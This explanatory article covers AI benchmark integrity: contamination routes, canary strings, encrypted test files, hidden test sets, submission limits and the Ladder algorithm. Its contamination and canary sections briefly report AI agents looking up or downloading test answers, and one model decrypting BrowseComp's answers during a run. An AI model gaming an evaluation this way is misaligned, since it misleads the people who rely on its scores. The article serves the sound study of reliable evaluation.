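# Integrity rules for AI benchmarks and whether they can be enforced

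## What benchmark rules forbid and why they rest on trust

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI systems. The first benchmarks appeared in the late 1950s, and the method has stayed simple. As computer scientist Moritz Hardt describes it in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the data is split into a training part and a test part, people can do anything they like with the training part, and their models are ranked on the test part.

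Much now depends on benchmark results. Company heads cite their scores on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, to shareholders. A poor showing on a speech benchmark in 1987 helped cause a long shortage of AI funding, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). But a score is evidence of ability only if the model wasn't trained on the test. Keeping training and test data apart is perhaps the most important rule in machine learning, according to the University of Oxford's *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations*, and is taught to first-year students. Benchmark organizers add other rules, most of which govern what happens inside the company that built the model, where nobody else can look.

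### How a score comes about

SWE-bench Verified, an older benchmark of bug fixing, illustrates the parts of a benchmark. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, each item consists of a bug report and a real software project as it stood before someone fixed the bug. The model reads both and writes a patch, or change to the code. The scorer, here an automatic program, applies the patch and runs the tests that failed because of the bug, which should now pass, and tests that passed before, which should still pass. A model that solves 400 of 500 items scores 80%.

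The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools and prompts, sets its time limit and controls its internet access. A harness that provides more time or better tools can raise the score of an unchanged model, so some rules govern the harness as well.

Three parties have a stake in a benchmark score. The maintainer writes the benchmark, hosts it and sets its rules. The developer trains the model. The reader, who may be a customer, an investor or a regulator, relies on the score and usually sees nothing else. How much the maintainer sees depends on who runs the test, which is often the developer. SWE-bench submitters can run evaluations on their own machines for every version except Multimodal, which has to go through the maintainers' tool.

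### Five kinds of forbidden conduct

| Conduct | Who can observe a breach | What the maintainer normally sees |
|---|---|---|
| Training on test items | The developer, if it searches its training data; anyone, if it publishes that data | The finished model's answers |
| Tuning the model or its setup for one test | The developer's staff | A high score |
| Exceeding a limit on submissions | The maintainer, if its own server does the scoring | A count for each account, or nothing if developers score themselves |
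| Reporting only the best of many attempts | The developer | The attempt that the developer chose to send |
| Looking up answers during the run | Whoever holds the record of the run | That record, if the rules require it |

Checking directly whether a model trained on test items requires its training data, which most developers of leading models do not release. Some release the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, but the weights do not list the data used. *Test of Time* (2025) therefore describes direct audits of contamination as extremely difficult at scale.

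Tuning for the test, or test-specific optimization, is an even harder offense to identify. It means changing a model or its setup to raise its score on one benchmark without a matching gain in the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Two developers might each add thousands of bug-fixing exercises to their training data, one to build a better programming assistant and the other to rank higher on a leaderboard. Their files could be identical, and the difference would appear, if at all, in how well the models did on other tasks.

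Limits on submissions and bans on selective reporting both guard against lucky scores. The University of Cambridge's *Dataset splitting*, a teaching page, says that researchers should ideally use test data once, and gives the example of someone whose method gets 64% on 100 test items while a rival's gets 68%. That person may be tempted to change a setting and try again. Suppose none of the changes helps, so the method's true accuracy stays at 64%. On 100 items, chance alone moves a score by about 5 points in either direction, so each new try has roughly a one-in-six chance of beating 68%. Over ten independent tries, the chance of beating it at least once is above 80%. The real figure is lower because variants of one method tend to get the same items right, but a developer who reports only the best result will still report too high a score.

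Some evidence suggests that the damage can be small. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* covers more than a hundred contests on Kaggle, a competition platform, in which entrants tested themselves repeatedly against the same set of items. It compares the public rankings with the final ones and finds little sign of serious distortion. But those contests based their final rankings on a separate set used only once, a check that a developer picking among private runs does not face.

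Lookups during the run are the most visible breach, because an AI agent (a model that works through tools over many steps) leaves a transcript of what it did. In 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, the US standards agency, learned from other evaluators' published transcripts that they ran SWE-bench Verified without internet access, while the center had allowed it. The benchmark's documentation did not make clear which setup was preferred. Without the transcripts, the two sets of scores would have looked comparable.

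An honor-system rule is one that developers can normally break without the maintainer seeing it, so the maintainer has to take their word that they complied. The same rule can be enforceable in one setup and rest on trust in another. A maintainer can enforce a cap of three submissions, at least per account, if its own server does the scoring, but not if developers have the items and the scorer. Some trust is needed even when the maintainer runs the whole evaluation. ARC Prize, which runs a family of puzzle benchmarks, holds that the test taker must not know what the test will be, yet to test the leading models it has to send non-public tasks through other companies' online interfaces. It sets conditions on what those companies do with the data but has to rely on them to comply.

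### Accidents and cheating

Contamination means exposure of a model to test items, their answers or close copies of them, in training or during the test, whether or not anyone intended it. It is easy to cause by mistake. In July 2026 a German consortium released an open language model, Soofi S, whose training data was supposed to include rephrased practice questions from 25 benchmarks. The software that gathered them took whatever was labelled "train". One benchmark, a set of science questions called GPQA, has no practice questions, and its whole test is online under that label. So rephrased test questions went into the training data, in English and in German, as The Decoder reported in *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026). The model's GPQA score rose from 32.3 to 43.4 during training, much as its scores on other tests did, and nobody on the team noticed the problem.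 Outsiders found it because the consortium had published the data, and the consortium then dropped GPQA from its results.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a smaller project, reports that 175 of its own 450 logic items, or 38.9%, shared a run of 13 words with the training pool. The items and the matching training text came from the same collection, which the team had never checked because it assumed the collection was reserved for testing. Removing the items changed the scores of individual model variants by 0.7 to 22.2 points, so a reader cannot correct for contamination by subtracting a fixed amount from every score.

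Careful screening does not guarantee clean training data either. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training an open model, sampled about 20 eight-word phrases from each test item, searched its training conversations for them, and dropped any conversation that contained at least half of one item's phrases. This search and its other checks removed 4,187 of about nine million examples. The paper considered large-scale contamination very unlikely after that, but said it could not rule out all leakage.

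Leaked test items raise a model's expected score by the same amount whether the leak was deliberate or accidental. Let *c* be the share of items that leaked, *p* the model's chance of solving an item it has not seen, and *m* its chance of solving a leaked one. The expected score is (1 − *c*)*p* + *cm*, which exceeds the expected score without leaks by *c*(*m* − *p*). If 38.9% of the items leaked, and the model solves 50% of unseen items and 90% of leaked ones, the score is almost 16 points too high. A buyer who picks the wrong model because of those points loses just as much if the leak was an accident.

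Deliberate contamination is also a breach of trust, since the developer knows that the score is unsound and lets others rely on it. Outsiders have difficulty distinguishing it from accidental contamination. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks that agents carry out on a computer's command line, has named several offenders. According to Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity Update*, the company OpenBlock stored encrypted solutions inside its agent, which is hard to do by accident, and later apologized publicly. Another company, QuantFlow, uploaded each task's folder of tests as part of its agent's setup and said this was left over from moving code between systems. OpenBlock had also once altered the time limits. It said it had not known that this was cheating, and Terminal-Bench (2025) put the agent back on the leaderboard after a rerun with the correct limits. In each case, others could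 examine the files and settings but had only the company's account of its motive.

Evaluators define "cheating" differently. NIST applies the word to any solution that violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model understood. Terminal-Bench uses it only for the actions of people who submit, and calls a model's own exploitation of loopholes "reward hacking".

Accidents can defeat honor-system rules even when developers are honest, because a developer can vouch only for what it knows. The Soofi team, for example, would have vouched for GPQA in good faith.

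### Five routes to an inflated score

A common remedy is to keep the test items secret. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) argues that this closes one of five routes by which telltale information can reach a model. The routes are distinguished by whether the information arrived in training or during the run and, if in training, by what it was about.

Direct contamination involves the test item itself, in any form. The Soofi case counts as direct contamination, even though the questions had been reworded and translated, because keeping the test items secret would have prevented it. Training on reworded items can have a large effect. Angulo and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which it raised a fairly small model to the level of GPT-4, which was a far stronger model at the time.

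Derivative contamination occurs when a test item is private but its source was in the model's training data. For example, someone might write a private genetics test from case reports published on the web. A model trained on those reports can recall the link between patient and gene without reasoning about the evidence, so the test is compromised from the day it is written.

Temporal contamination occurs when a model's training data extends past the event it is asked to predict. For example, a model asked to predict from old evidence which gene causes a disease can recall the answer if its training data includes the discovery. A search for matching text may miss this because the question itself may be newly worded.

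Distributional contamination occurs when a model has trained on so many problems with the same template that it can skip the reasoning a test problem was meant to require, even though no test item leaked. Models that do well on freshly written word problems often fail when someone renames the people, changes the numbers or adds an irrelevant clause.

Acquired contamination happens during the test. Agents working on SWE-bench Verified searched the project's version history and found information about the code's later state. The ForgeCode agent downloaded solutions to Terminal-Bench tasks from the internet and copied them into its own instruction file.

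It follows from these definitions that a private test set keeps items out of training data but cannot withdraw the case reports, undo the discovery, make a common template rare or remove the answers from a version history. Secrecy can still reduce acquired contamination, as long as no copy of the items reaches the web. The company Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online. Blocking Hugging Face, the site that hosted many of the benchmarks, lowered the models' performance by about 15%, according to NIST. Those models would have found much less if the items had been secret.

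The types of contamination also differ in who can check for them. Whoever runs the test can check for distributional contamination by altering names and numbers, and for most acquired contamination by reading transcripts. Checking for the other three often requires the training data or its verified cutoff date, which only the developer has.

Angulo and colleagues tested how reliably people can apply the scheme. They gave a manual to two coders who had not helped design it, and asked them to record what 41 documents disclosed about eight matters, including precautions against each type. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. On the 29 documents in the main pass, kappa ranged from 0.00 to 0.35, with a median of 0.21. One coder who later repeated some of the work matched the earlier codes at 0.84.

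Part of this is an artifact of how kappa is calculated. For derivative contamination, the coders agreed 79% of the time, but nearly always that the document contained nothing on the subject, and kappa largely discounts agreement expected by chance. This doesn't explain the result for acquired contamination, where the coders agreed on only 55% of documents and ten of their eighteen remaining disputes were about whether the type applied at all. The study tested how people read disclosures, and nobody has yet systematically applied the five types to a broad set of known leaks. The types work as a checklist of what can go wrong, but they are not yet a dependable way to classify actual cases.

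The coders did better on direct contamination. They examined the first capability score in each of the 38 documents in the final count. Twelve of these documents were system cards, the reports that developers publish with a new model. The coders found no mention in any of the twelve of a precaution against test items having leaked into training for that score.

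## Canary strings and requests not to train on the test

The easiest precaution against leaked test items is a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that the maintainer pastes into every file of a benchmark, usually next to a request not to train on the contents. A developer searches its training data for the string and drops every document that contains it. This is much faster than comparing each document with every question in every benchmark.

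The practice began with BIG-bench, a large collection of language-model tests published in 2022. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) reports that every BIG-bench task includes the same globally unique identifier (GUID). A GUID has 32 hexadecimal digits, which allows about 3 × 10³⁸ combinations, so nobody will arrive at the same one by chance.

Other benchmark maintainers then made their own canaries, and many included BIG-bench's string in theirs. According to *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, a forum post, they did this so that a developer filtering for BIG-bench's string would also drop their files, even if the developer had never heard of their benchmark. Bloggers who write about AI evaluations also add the string to their posts. The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organization, has a separate canary. Safety researchers have an extra reason to want one,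 since a model that has read a safety test may recognize it. By 2024 a canary counted as good practice. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) scored 24 benchmarks against 46 recommended practices, one of which was to include a unique identifier or encrypt the test items.

A maintainer has to add a canary before publishing the benchmark. Braun (2026) points out in *Excess Separability* that the method therefore does nothing for benchmarks already in use without one. Their maintainers could add a string now, but not to the copies other people already hold.

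### How test items get past the filter

A canary filter detects only the canary string. Someone who pastes a single question into a forum to argue about the answer will normally leave out the string, and a website that converts the benchmark's files to another format, or a translator, may drop it too. Angulo and colleagues list canaries only among the defenses against direct contamination, and even there a canary protects a test item only if the string stays with it.

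Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found this kind of leftover in its own training data. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, describes three filters:

- The first drops documents that contain five or more exact question-and-answer pairs from a benchmark.
- The second compares runs of 20 consecutive tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and drops documents that overlap with a benchmark by more than 40%.
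- The third drops documents that contain the BIG-bench canary or the Alignment Research Center's, in some cases together with the files that belong with them.

Staff then searched the remaining data by hand and still found reworded questions, official solutions and model-written answers from AIME, an American school mathematics contest that is also used as an AI benchmark.

In one transcript, the model had to work out a probability, reduce it to lowest terms and add the numerator to the denominator. It subtracted one case too many and got 27,903/32,768. The numerator and denominator of that fraction add up to 60,671, but the model wrote that they add up to 237, which is the correct answer to the problem. (The right fraction is 27,904/32,768, or 109/128.) Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had memorized the answer. AIME's organizers write for pupils and have no reason to attach a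 canary. Anthropic suggests that people who write public evaluations, and people who publish models' answers to them, should attach one.

Rewording a test item defeats both canary strings and text matching. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) found that documents matching test items in content but not in wording are common in the training data of Olmo 3, an open model. A model that has learned test items can also pass them on in text it writes for another model to train on, and that text will not contain the canary string.

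A single leaked copy can matter more than its length suggests, because developers usually score the documents they collect with an automatic quality classifier and train only on the best. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a set of English-French models, tested how four such classifiers ranked benchmark items hidden in a large web collection. In general, the classifiers that made training more efficient also ranked the benchmark items higher. With one of them, used for the open model OLMo 2, keeping only the top 5% of documents makes a leaked item about 20 times more likely to appear in a given batch of training data, because the item remains in a pool one-twentieth the original size.

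None of this involves bad faith, but a developer that wants to cheat can ignore the canary or search for it to find test files quickly.

### What a recited canary proves

A canary can also provide evidence of what a model was trained on, because a model that can write out the string probably had a document containing it in its training data. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* lists five models that have reproduced BIG-bench's canary: GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The last two came out in November 2025, so the list leaves out the leading models of 2026.

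A model that reproduces the canary string can't have produced its 32 random digits by chance. Unless the model looked the string up on the web during the test, its developer must have let at least one document containing it into the training data. But that document may not have contained any test items. It could have been a blog post about evaluations, a discussion of canaries, or a file from one of the later benchmarks that borrowed the string. The borrowing gave small benchmarks some protection, but it also made reproducing the string much weaker evidence that a model was trained on BIG-bench itself.

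A model's failure to recite the string is also weak evidence that it didn't train on the test. The model may have trained on copies of the test that had lost the string, or may have seen the string too rarely to memorize it.

The evidence of training on BIG-bench is strongest for GPT-4, because it includes more than the canary string. *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text* (Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues, 2023) notes that OpenAI found BIG-bench too badly compromised to use at all. A later test, quoted in the blog post *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024), tried 19 BIG-bench tasks on GPT-4-base, the version of the model from before OpenAI turned it into a chat assistant. The model perfectly recalled large portions of the code for four tasks, including one on simple arithmetic and one on measuring social bias, and it would not have learned that code from a discussion of canaries. For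 the other four models on the list, the string is the only evidence.

Claude Opus 4.5 is the odd case because Anthropic reported filtering out documents that contained the exact string the model reproduces. The forum post calls this mysterious and offers no explanation. Formatting may be the cause, though nobody outside Anthropic can check. An exact search misses a string that a line break or stray character has split, and Anthropic said that unusual formatting had let evaluation documents get past its filters.

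Newer benchmarks are designed to make a model's recitation of the canary more informative. *AgentFairBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents discriminate, has a 28-character canary and a rule for deciding when a model has reproduced it. A program first looks for the exact string, ignoring capitalization and extra spaces. It then looks for near misses, such as a string with one wrong letter, using the similarity 1 − *d*/*L*, where *d* is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one string into the other and *L* is the length of the longer one.

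It could also produce false positives. The first 22 characters are the benchmark's name, the word "canary" and two hyphens, which a model could guess without having seen the string. Only the last six are arbitrary. A model that got the first 22 right and the last six wrong would still score 1 − 6/28, or about 0.79, so any threshold below that would flag models that have only learned the usual format of such strings.

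The same canary string appears in the benchmark's public files and on every item of its unpublished set. The maintainers reason that if a model reproduces the string and its developer never had access to the public files, the unpublished items have leaked. But they can hardly show that no crawler ever fetched the public files for a given developer. A different string on the unpublished items would distinguish a leak of those items from exposure to the public files.

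### Filtering by question instead

Dave Orr, who has direct knowledge of how Google filters Gemini's training data, has confirmed that the company searches for benchmark questions and removes text that includes them. It doesn't filter on canary strings. It is therefore unsurprising that Gemini 3 Pro recited the string, and this doesn't suggest that Google broke its own rule.

*Reasons to care about Canary Strings* objects that this is the weaker method because it would let through several kinds of material: benchmarks that Google did not think to exclude, transcripts of a model working through test problems in a blog post marked with a canary, and a discussion among ornithologists about the answer to a benchmark question on hummingbirds. In reply, Orr called Google's filter the stronger method and said Google chose it because it should catch the transcripts and the hummingbird discussion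 with or without a canary. Orr did not defend leaving canaries out, though, and said "if it were up to me I would do both".

Orr is right about the hummingbirds. Ornithologists discussing a question would have no reason to paste in a canary string, so a filter that searches for canaries would miss their discussion. A filter that searches for the benchmark's questions might catch it if they quote the question. The first example is harder to answer, because a filter can't search for a benchmark's questions until someone puts that benchmark on the list, and Orr doesn't address unlisted benchmarks.

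Suppose a blogger writes a 2,000-token post that quotes one 120-token benchmark question in full and adds the canary. The post contains 1,981 runs of 20 tokens, and 101 of them lie entirely inside the quoted question. If overlap means the share of the post's runs that also occur in the benchmark, the overlap is about 5%, far below Anthropic's limit of 40%. One quoted question also falls short of the five exact pairs that trigger Anthropic's first filter. The table covers several versions of the post.

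| Version of the post | Canary filter | Question filter, as Orr describes it | Anthropic's two text filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with canary | Drops it | Drops it | Keep it |
| Copied to a forum without the canary | Keeps it | Drops it | Keep it |
| Translated into German, with canary | Drops it | Probably keeps it | Keep it |
| Translated into German, without the canary | Keeps it | Probably keeps it | Keep it |
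| Original, but the developer has not listed the benchmark | Drops it | Keeps it | Keep it |

A developer that ran both the canary filter and the question filter would miss only the German version without the canary. Searching for one more string would add very little computation to a pipeline that already searches for thousands of questions, so the extra computation is unlikely to explain Google's choice. The canary filter would also remove some harmless text, such as posts about canary strings.

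### Encrypted files, licenses and plain requests

Encryption does not depend on the developer remembering to filter. Jacovi and colleagues recommend that maintainers put test files in a password-protected archive and publish the password beside it. The password is meant to stop web crawlers, which collect readable text in bulk and don't normally enter passwords. A researcher needs only a few extra seconds to open the archive. Jacovi and colleagues warn that compression without a password is not enough, because some crawling systems unpack compressed files automatically.

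The method relies on "sincere actors", developers who want clean test data and would not cheat. It does not stop a person from opening the archive and training on the contents, and it may not stop an AI agent, which can use a password as a person would. In two runs on BrowseComp, a test of web research, Claude Opus 4.6 found the benchmark's code and canary string and decrypted the answers, according to *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance*, a summary of a post by Anthropic.

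One careless user can also undo the protection for everyone by uploading a readable copy. Jacovi and colleagues therefore pair encryption with a license that forbids distributing altered versions, such as Creative Commons' "No Derivatives" license, so that nobody may lawfully repost the decrypted files. This gives the maintainer a legal claim against anyone who reposts them, if the maintainer can identify that person. The license is much less useful against a developer that decrypts the files and trains on them in private, because the clause covers distribution and the maintainer would have no way of knowing about the training.

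They also ask sites that host datasets to leave test items out of their online viewers, because displaying the text there often puts it back within a crawler's reach. They ask for the same care with sample questions in papers and online demonstrations, and with the worked examples that researchers put in a prompt to show a model what is wanted. People copy those examples from one project to the next until they are all over the web.

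Running a test can expose its questions, since a company that receives them through its online interface may be free to train on them later. Jacovi and colleagues advise treating any such question as compromised from the first use, and refusing to test a company's models until it offers a way to exclude test data from training. At the time, OpenAI had promised this exclusion for some uses of its programming interface starting March 1, 2023, but not for questions typed into ChatGPT. Such a boycott can pressure companies only if many researchers join, and a researcher who refuses to test the leading models gives up the results most readers want.

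The simplest measure is to ask crawlers not to collect the benchmark, by listing its pages in a file on the website called robots.txt. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) states that the company's crawler follows these instructions and does not access pages that require a password, a sign-in or a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to block automated visitors. A maintainer who puts a benchmark behind a login can therefore expect that this crawler will not collect it from there. However, this commitment covers only the crawler, and Anthropic also trains on public and private datasets and on text generated by other models, any of which could include a copy from elsewhere.

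That card has no section on decontamination, unlike the one for Claude Opus 4.5 ten months earlier. It mentions deduplication and classification among the company's methods for cleaning data, but its contents list has no heading for canary filtering. Anthropic may well still filter for canary strings, since companies are free to leave such details out. OpenAI urged "strict adherence to canary strings" when filtering training data in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), but this advice doesn't describe how OpenAI filters its own data.

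In the September card, Anthropic does admit that the source material for one test may have been in the training data. Mythos 5.1 scored 91.33% without tools on mathematics problems drawn from research abstracts posted in June 2026, the month its training data ends. Anthropic wrote that it had not checked whether the data included any of those abstracts.

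## Hidden test sets and limits on submissions

A maintainer who does not want to rely on developers' filters can leave part of the benchmark unpublished. Machine learning contests usually publish the test questions and withhold the answers. Entrants submit their answers, and the organizer's server marks them and returns a score. Benchmarks for language models often withhold the questions as well, so the maintainer has to run each model itself. AILuminate, a safety benchmark, keeps a hidden set of prompts, for example.

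A hidden test set offers some protection even if every developer ignores canary strings, because web crawlers can't collect unpublished questions. But it still leaks in two ways. Each score the maintainer reports reveals a little about the answers, and someone who collects enough scores can combine them. A company that keeps its model on its own servers, as the leading developers do, also receives every question the maintainer puts to the model.

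### Recovering answers from scores

On a test of *n* yes/no items with secret answers, someone who hasn't read the questions could fill in *k* answer sheets at random, submit them all and note the scores. They could then reverse every answer on each sheet that scored below half, and make a final sheet by giving each item the answer that most of the sheets now give.

A random sheet gets *n*/2 items right on average, with a standard deviation of √*n*/2. On 1,000 items that is 500, give or take 16. Reversing every answer on a sheet with 484 right answers produces one with 516. Reversing all the sheets that score below 500 raises the average to about 512.6, because a normally distributed quantity lies on average √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations from its mean. Each sheet is then right on any given item with probability 1/2 + 1/√(2π*n*), or about 51.3%.

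That edge is tiny on one sheet, but the vote combines the edges of all *k*. On any one item, the number of correct votes averages *k*/2 + *k*/√(2π*n*), with a standard deviation of about √*k*/2. The average therefore lies √(2*k*/(π*n*)) standard deviations above *k*/2, the threshold for a majority, and the final sheet's expected score is about

Φ(√(2*k*/(π*n*))),

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity falls below the point *x* standard deviations above its mean. With *n* = 1,000 and *k* = 100, this is Φ(0.25), or 60%. The attacker's true skill is still 50%. Submitting the best of the 100 random sheets, without any voting, would give about 54%. With 1,000 sheets, the vote reaches 79%.

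*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a slightly weaker version of this attack, which discards the low-scoring sheets instead of reversing them, and proves that its gain grows in proportion to √(*k*/*n*). The paper also simulates the attack on 12,000 yes/no items, of which the leaderboard used 4,000. Without needing to know which 4,000 counted, the attacker produced a final sheet that scored well above one half on the leaderboard but close to one half on the other 8,000 items.

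Teams with real models don't submit random answer sheets, but a team that tries a hundred variants of its model and builds the next version from those that scored well is doing something similar but weaker, perhaps without meaning to.

How well the attack works also depends on the type of question. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman et al., 2019) showed that the worst-case gain shrinks as the number of possible answers to each item grows, until it is roughly one extra item per submission. Yes/no tests are therefore the most exposed. On a test where each answer is a grid of colored cells, a random answer sheet would get nothing right, so the attacker would have no good sheets to combine.

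### Caps, rounding and the Ladder

The simplest remedy is to cap submissions. Since the gain grows with the square root of *k*, an attacker who gets a quarter as many submissions gains half as much. But a weekly cap only delays the attacker. At two submissions a week, the attacker in the example above can still collect all 100 scores in less than a year.

Rounding the scores offers limited protection. When Blum and Hardt wrote their paper, Kaggle rounded to five decimal places, which is far too fine to matter. Their proof still holds when reported scores are off by as much as 1/√*n*, or about 3 percentage points on a 1,000-item test. Rounding more coarsely than that would leave many serious competitors tied.

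Blum and Hardt's remedy is an algorithm called the Ladder, which gives an entrant a new score only if a submission beats their previous best by a set margin. Otherwise the server repeats the previous best score, and the entrant learns only that the new submission was not clearly better.

In the version that needs no tuning, the margin is one standard error of the difference between the two submissions, calculated item by item. For two random answer sheets on 1,000 items, that is about 2.2 points. Suppose the attacker's first sheet scores 50.8%. The next sheet must score above 53.0% to change the reported score, and about 3% of random sheets do. After that, the threshold is above 55%, which fewer than one random sheet in 2,000 will exceed. When a sheet falls short, the attacker sees the previous score again, so they can't tell which of those sheets are better.

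Honest entrants have a smaller margin to beat, because two versions of one model agree on most items. If they disagree on 4% of 1,000 items, the margin is about 0.6 points. But an entrant who makes a real improvement of 0.3 points will still see no change in the reported score.

The Ladder's main advantage is that its error grows slowly as submissions increase. Under ordinary scoring, the worst-case error grows with √*k*, so going from 100 submissions to 10,000 makes it ten times as large. Under the Ladder, the worst-case error is proportional to (log *k*/*n*)^(1/3), and the same increase makes it about 1.26 times as large. Blum and Hardt also proved that no method can do better than √(log *k*/*n*), ignoring constants. Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, narrowed the gap with a randomized version whose error shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*^0.4 instead of 1/*n*^(1/3).

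Blum and Hardt tried the Ladder on 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest on predicting photo quality. In the top ten of the final ranking, the only change was that sixth and eighth place swapped, and Blum and Hardt judged such small shifts not statistically significant. The contest had seen little overfitting to begin with, which made this an easy test in one respect, but the result suggests that the Ladder would not spoil an ordinary competition.

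The guarantee assumes one account per entrant. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds, so if someone has 30 accounts, the maintainer needs about 30 times as many items. Blum and Hardt suggest avoiding this by running one copy of the algorithm for each place on the leaderboard instead of one for each team.

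Cynthia Dwork and colleagues applied a similar idea to data analysis in general with the reusable holdout, described in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). The analyst can use the training data freely but can access the holdout, or hidden part, only through an algorithm. In the best-known version, the algorithm compares a result on the training data with the same result on the holdout. If the two roughly agree, it returns the training figure, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout. Otherwise, it returns the holdout figure with random noise added.

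Each disagreement reveals some information about the holdout. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) gives a limit on the number of bad hypotheses that grows with the square of the holdout's size, which is high for a holdout of thousands of items. The method fits modern AI benchmarks less well, because many of them have no training set to compare with. Leaderboard readers may also object to scores with deliberately added noise.

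### Baidu's 30 accounts

A well-known breach of a submission limit involved ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark whose 2012 contest set off the deep learning boom. The organizers kept the test answers on their server and allowed two submissions a week. On May 19, 2015, they announced that one group had evaded the limit by creating several accounts (ImageNet, 2015).

Two weeks later, ImageNet identified the group as a team from Baidu, the Chinese search company. Between November 28, 2014, and May 13, 2015, the team had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions, including more than 40 in five days in March. The limit allowed about 48 over the whole period. The organizers' server had received every submission, but they didn't notice the extra ones until May 14, five and a half months after they began.

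They gave two reasons why the extra submissions mattered. The team could pick the best of many nearly identical models, and it could use test results to choose which methods to develop further. The first advantage was small. ImageNet's test had 100,000 images, so chance moves the measured error rate of a model near 5% by about 0.07 percentage points. The luckiest of 200 unrelated models would look about 0.19 points better than it was, and the luckiest of 200 similar ones would gain less. But Google's and Microsoft's error rates were only 0.14 points apart, according to the BBC's *Chinese search giant Baidu disqualified from AI test*.

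The ImageNet organizers told Baidu's team that its results were not directly comparable with other people's and asked it to stay out of the challenge for 12 months. Press reports called this a disqualification or a ban, though it was worded as a request. After an inquiry, Baidu told its staff that the team's leader, Ren Wu, had directed junior engineers to exceed the submission limit.

Wu apologized in a message that ImageNet published but, after losing the job at Baidu, denied breaking any rule. According to the blog Zbigatron, Wu argued that no official rule set a number, and that the limit appeared only after someone submitted from one account. But ImageNet's test server page did state a limit: "you cannot make more than 2 submissions per week". The page didn't specify whether "you" meant a person, an account or a whole team. Maintainers can avoid this ambiguity by defining who counts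 as one entrant.

### How much damage repeated testing has done

Researchers reused ImageNet and a few other datasets for years, and the theory suggests that this could have made the scores meaningless. Two studies in 2019 tested whether it had. The Kaggle study, *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, found little overfitting. In the other, Benjamin Recht and colleagues made a new test set by repeating ImageNet's original collection procedure, then ran existing models on it.

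Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images than on the old ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder and that the models generalized poorly to them. If the drop had come from overfitting, with researchers gradually fitting their models to the quirks of the old images, later models should have lost more accuracy than earlier ones. Instead, the models stayed in nearly the same order, and a model that was one point better on the old test was typically more than one point better on the new one.

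According to the blog post *train test split* (2025), Recht distinguishes "adaptive overfitting", the harm that comes from looking at a test set too often, from "contextual overfitting", a drop in performance that occurs because new data differs from the old. Only the first is a reason to limit submissions. The post itself argues that benchmarks in general probably overstate performance by more than simulations suggest, partly because researchers don't search through model settings systematically and avoid publishing negative results.

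More recent experiments agree with the 2019 studies. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, van Gemert (2026) deliberately broke the textbook rule and chose models' settings by their test scores, on two image datasets and three language tasks. This raised scores, but often by little compared with other sources of noise. In many cases it picked the same model as tuning without the test set would have, and the rankings hardly changed. The results are reassuring for a leaderboard where everyone tunes on the test set to the same degree, but a team that does so while its rivals don't would still have an unfair advantage, as in the Baidu case.

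Blum and Hardt offered an explanation before most of this evidence existed. If researchers use the test only to check whether a new model clearly beats their previous best, and ignore small fluctuations, they are in effect running the Ladder by hand. Having many possible answers, as in ImageNet, also limits how much information leaks from the test set.

Moritz Hardt, who co-wrote both the Ladder paper and the Kaggle study, has since written *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a book about why benchmarks worked when, according to the publisher's description, they shouldn't have. Statisticians traditionally wanted test sets locked away, while machine learning researchers shared them freely. Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". According to Quanta Magazine, he believes they are now fundamentally broken, though not beyond repair.

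The evidence for optimism comes largely from image datasets, small language tasks and contests in which entrants learned about the answers only through scores. We can infer little from it about a developer that receives the test questions.

### Three levels of secrecy at ARC-AGI

ARC-AGI is ARC Prize's family of puzzle benchmarks. In the first two versions, each task shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the test taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC Prize divides the tasks in the second version, ARC-AGI-2, into sets with different levels of exposure.

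| Set | Tasks | Who can see them | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public training | 1,000 | Anyone | Training and practice |
| Public evaluation | 120 | Anyone | Developers' own tests |
| Semi-private | 120 | ARC Prize and, through their servers, the companies whose models it tests | Live contest ranking and the main leaderboard |
| Private | 120 | A very small number of trusted parties | Final contest ranking |

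The semi-private set exists because of the second leak. ARC Prize requires every company whose closed model it tests to agree not to retain the data. It also turns off web search during tests, since a model's search queries could expose semi-private tasks. It acknowledges that the set may still leak to a limited extent over time, and it releases a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year to give leading models fresh tasks. Sealed testing, in which neither side sees the other's secrets, would address this leak more directly.

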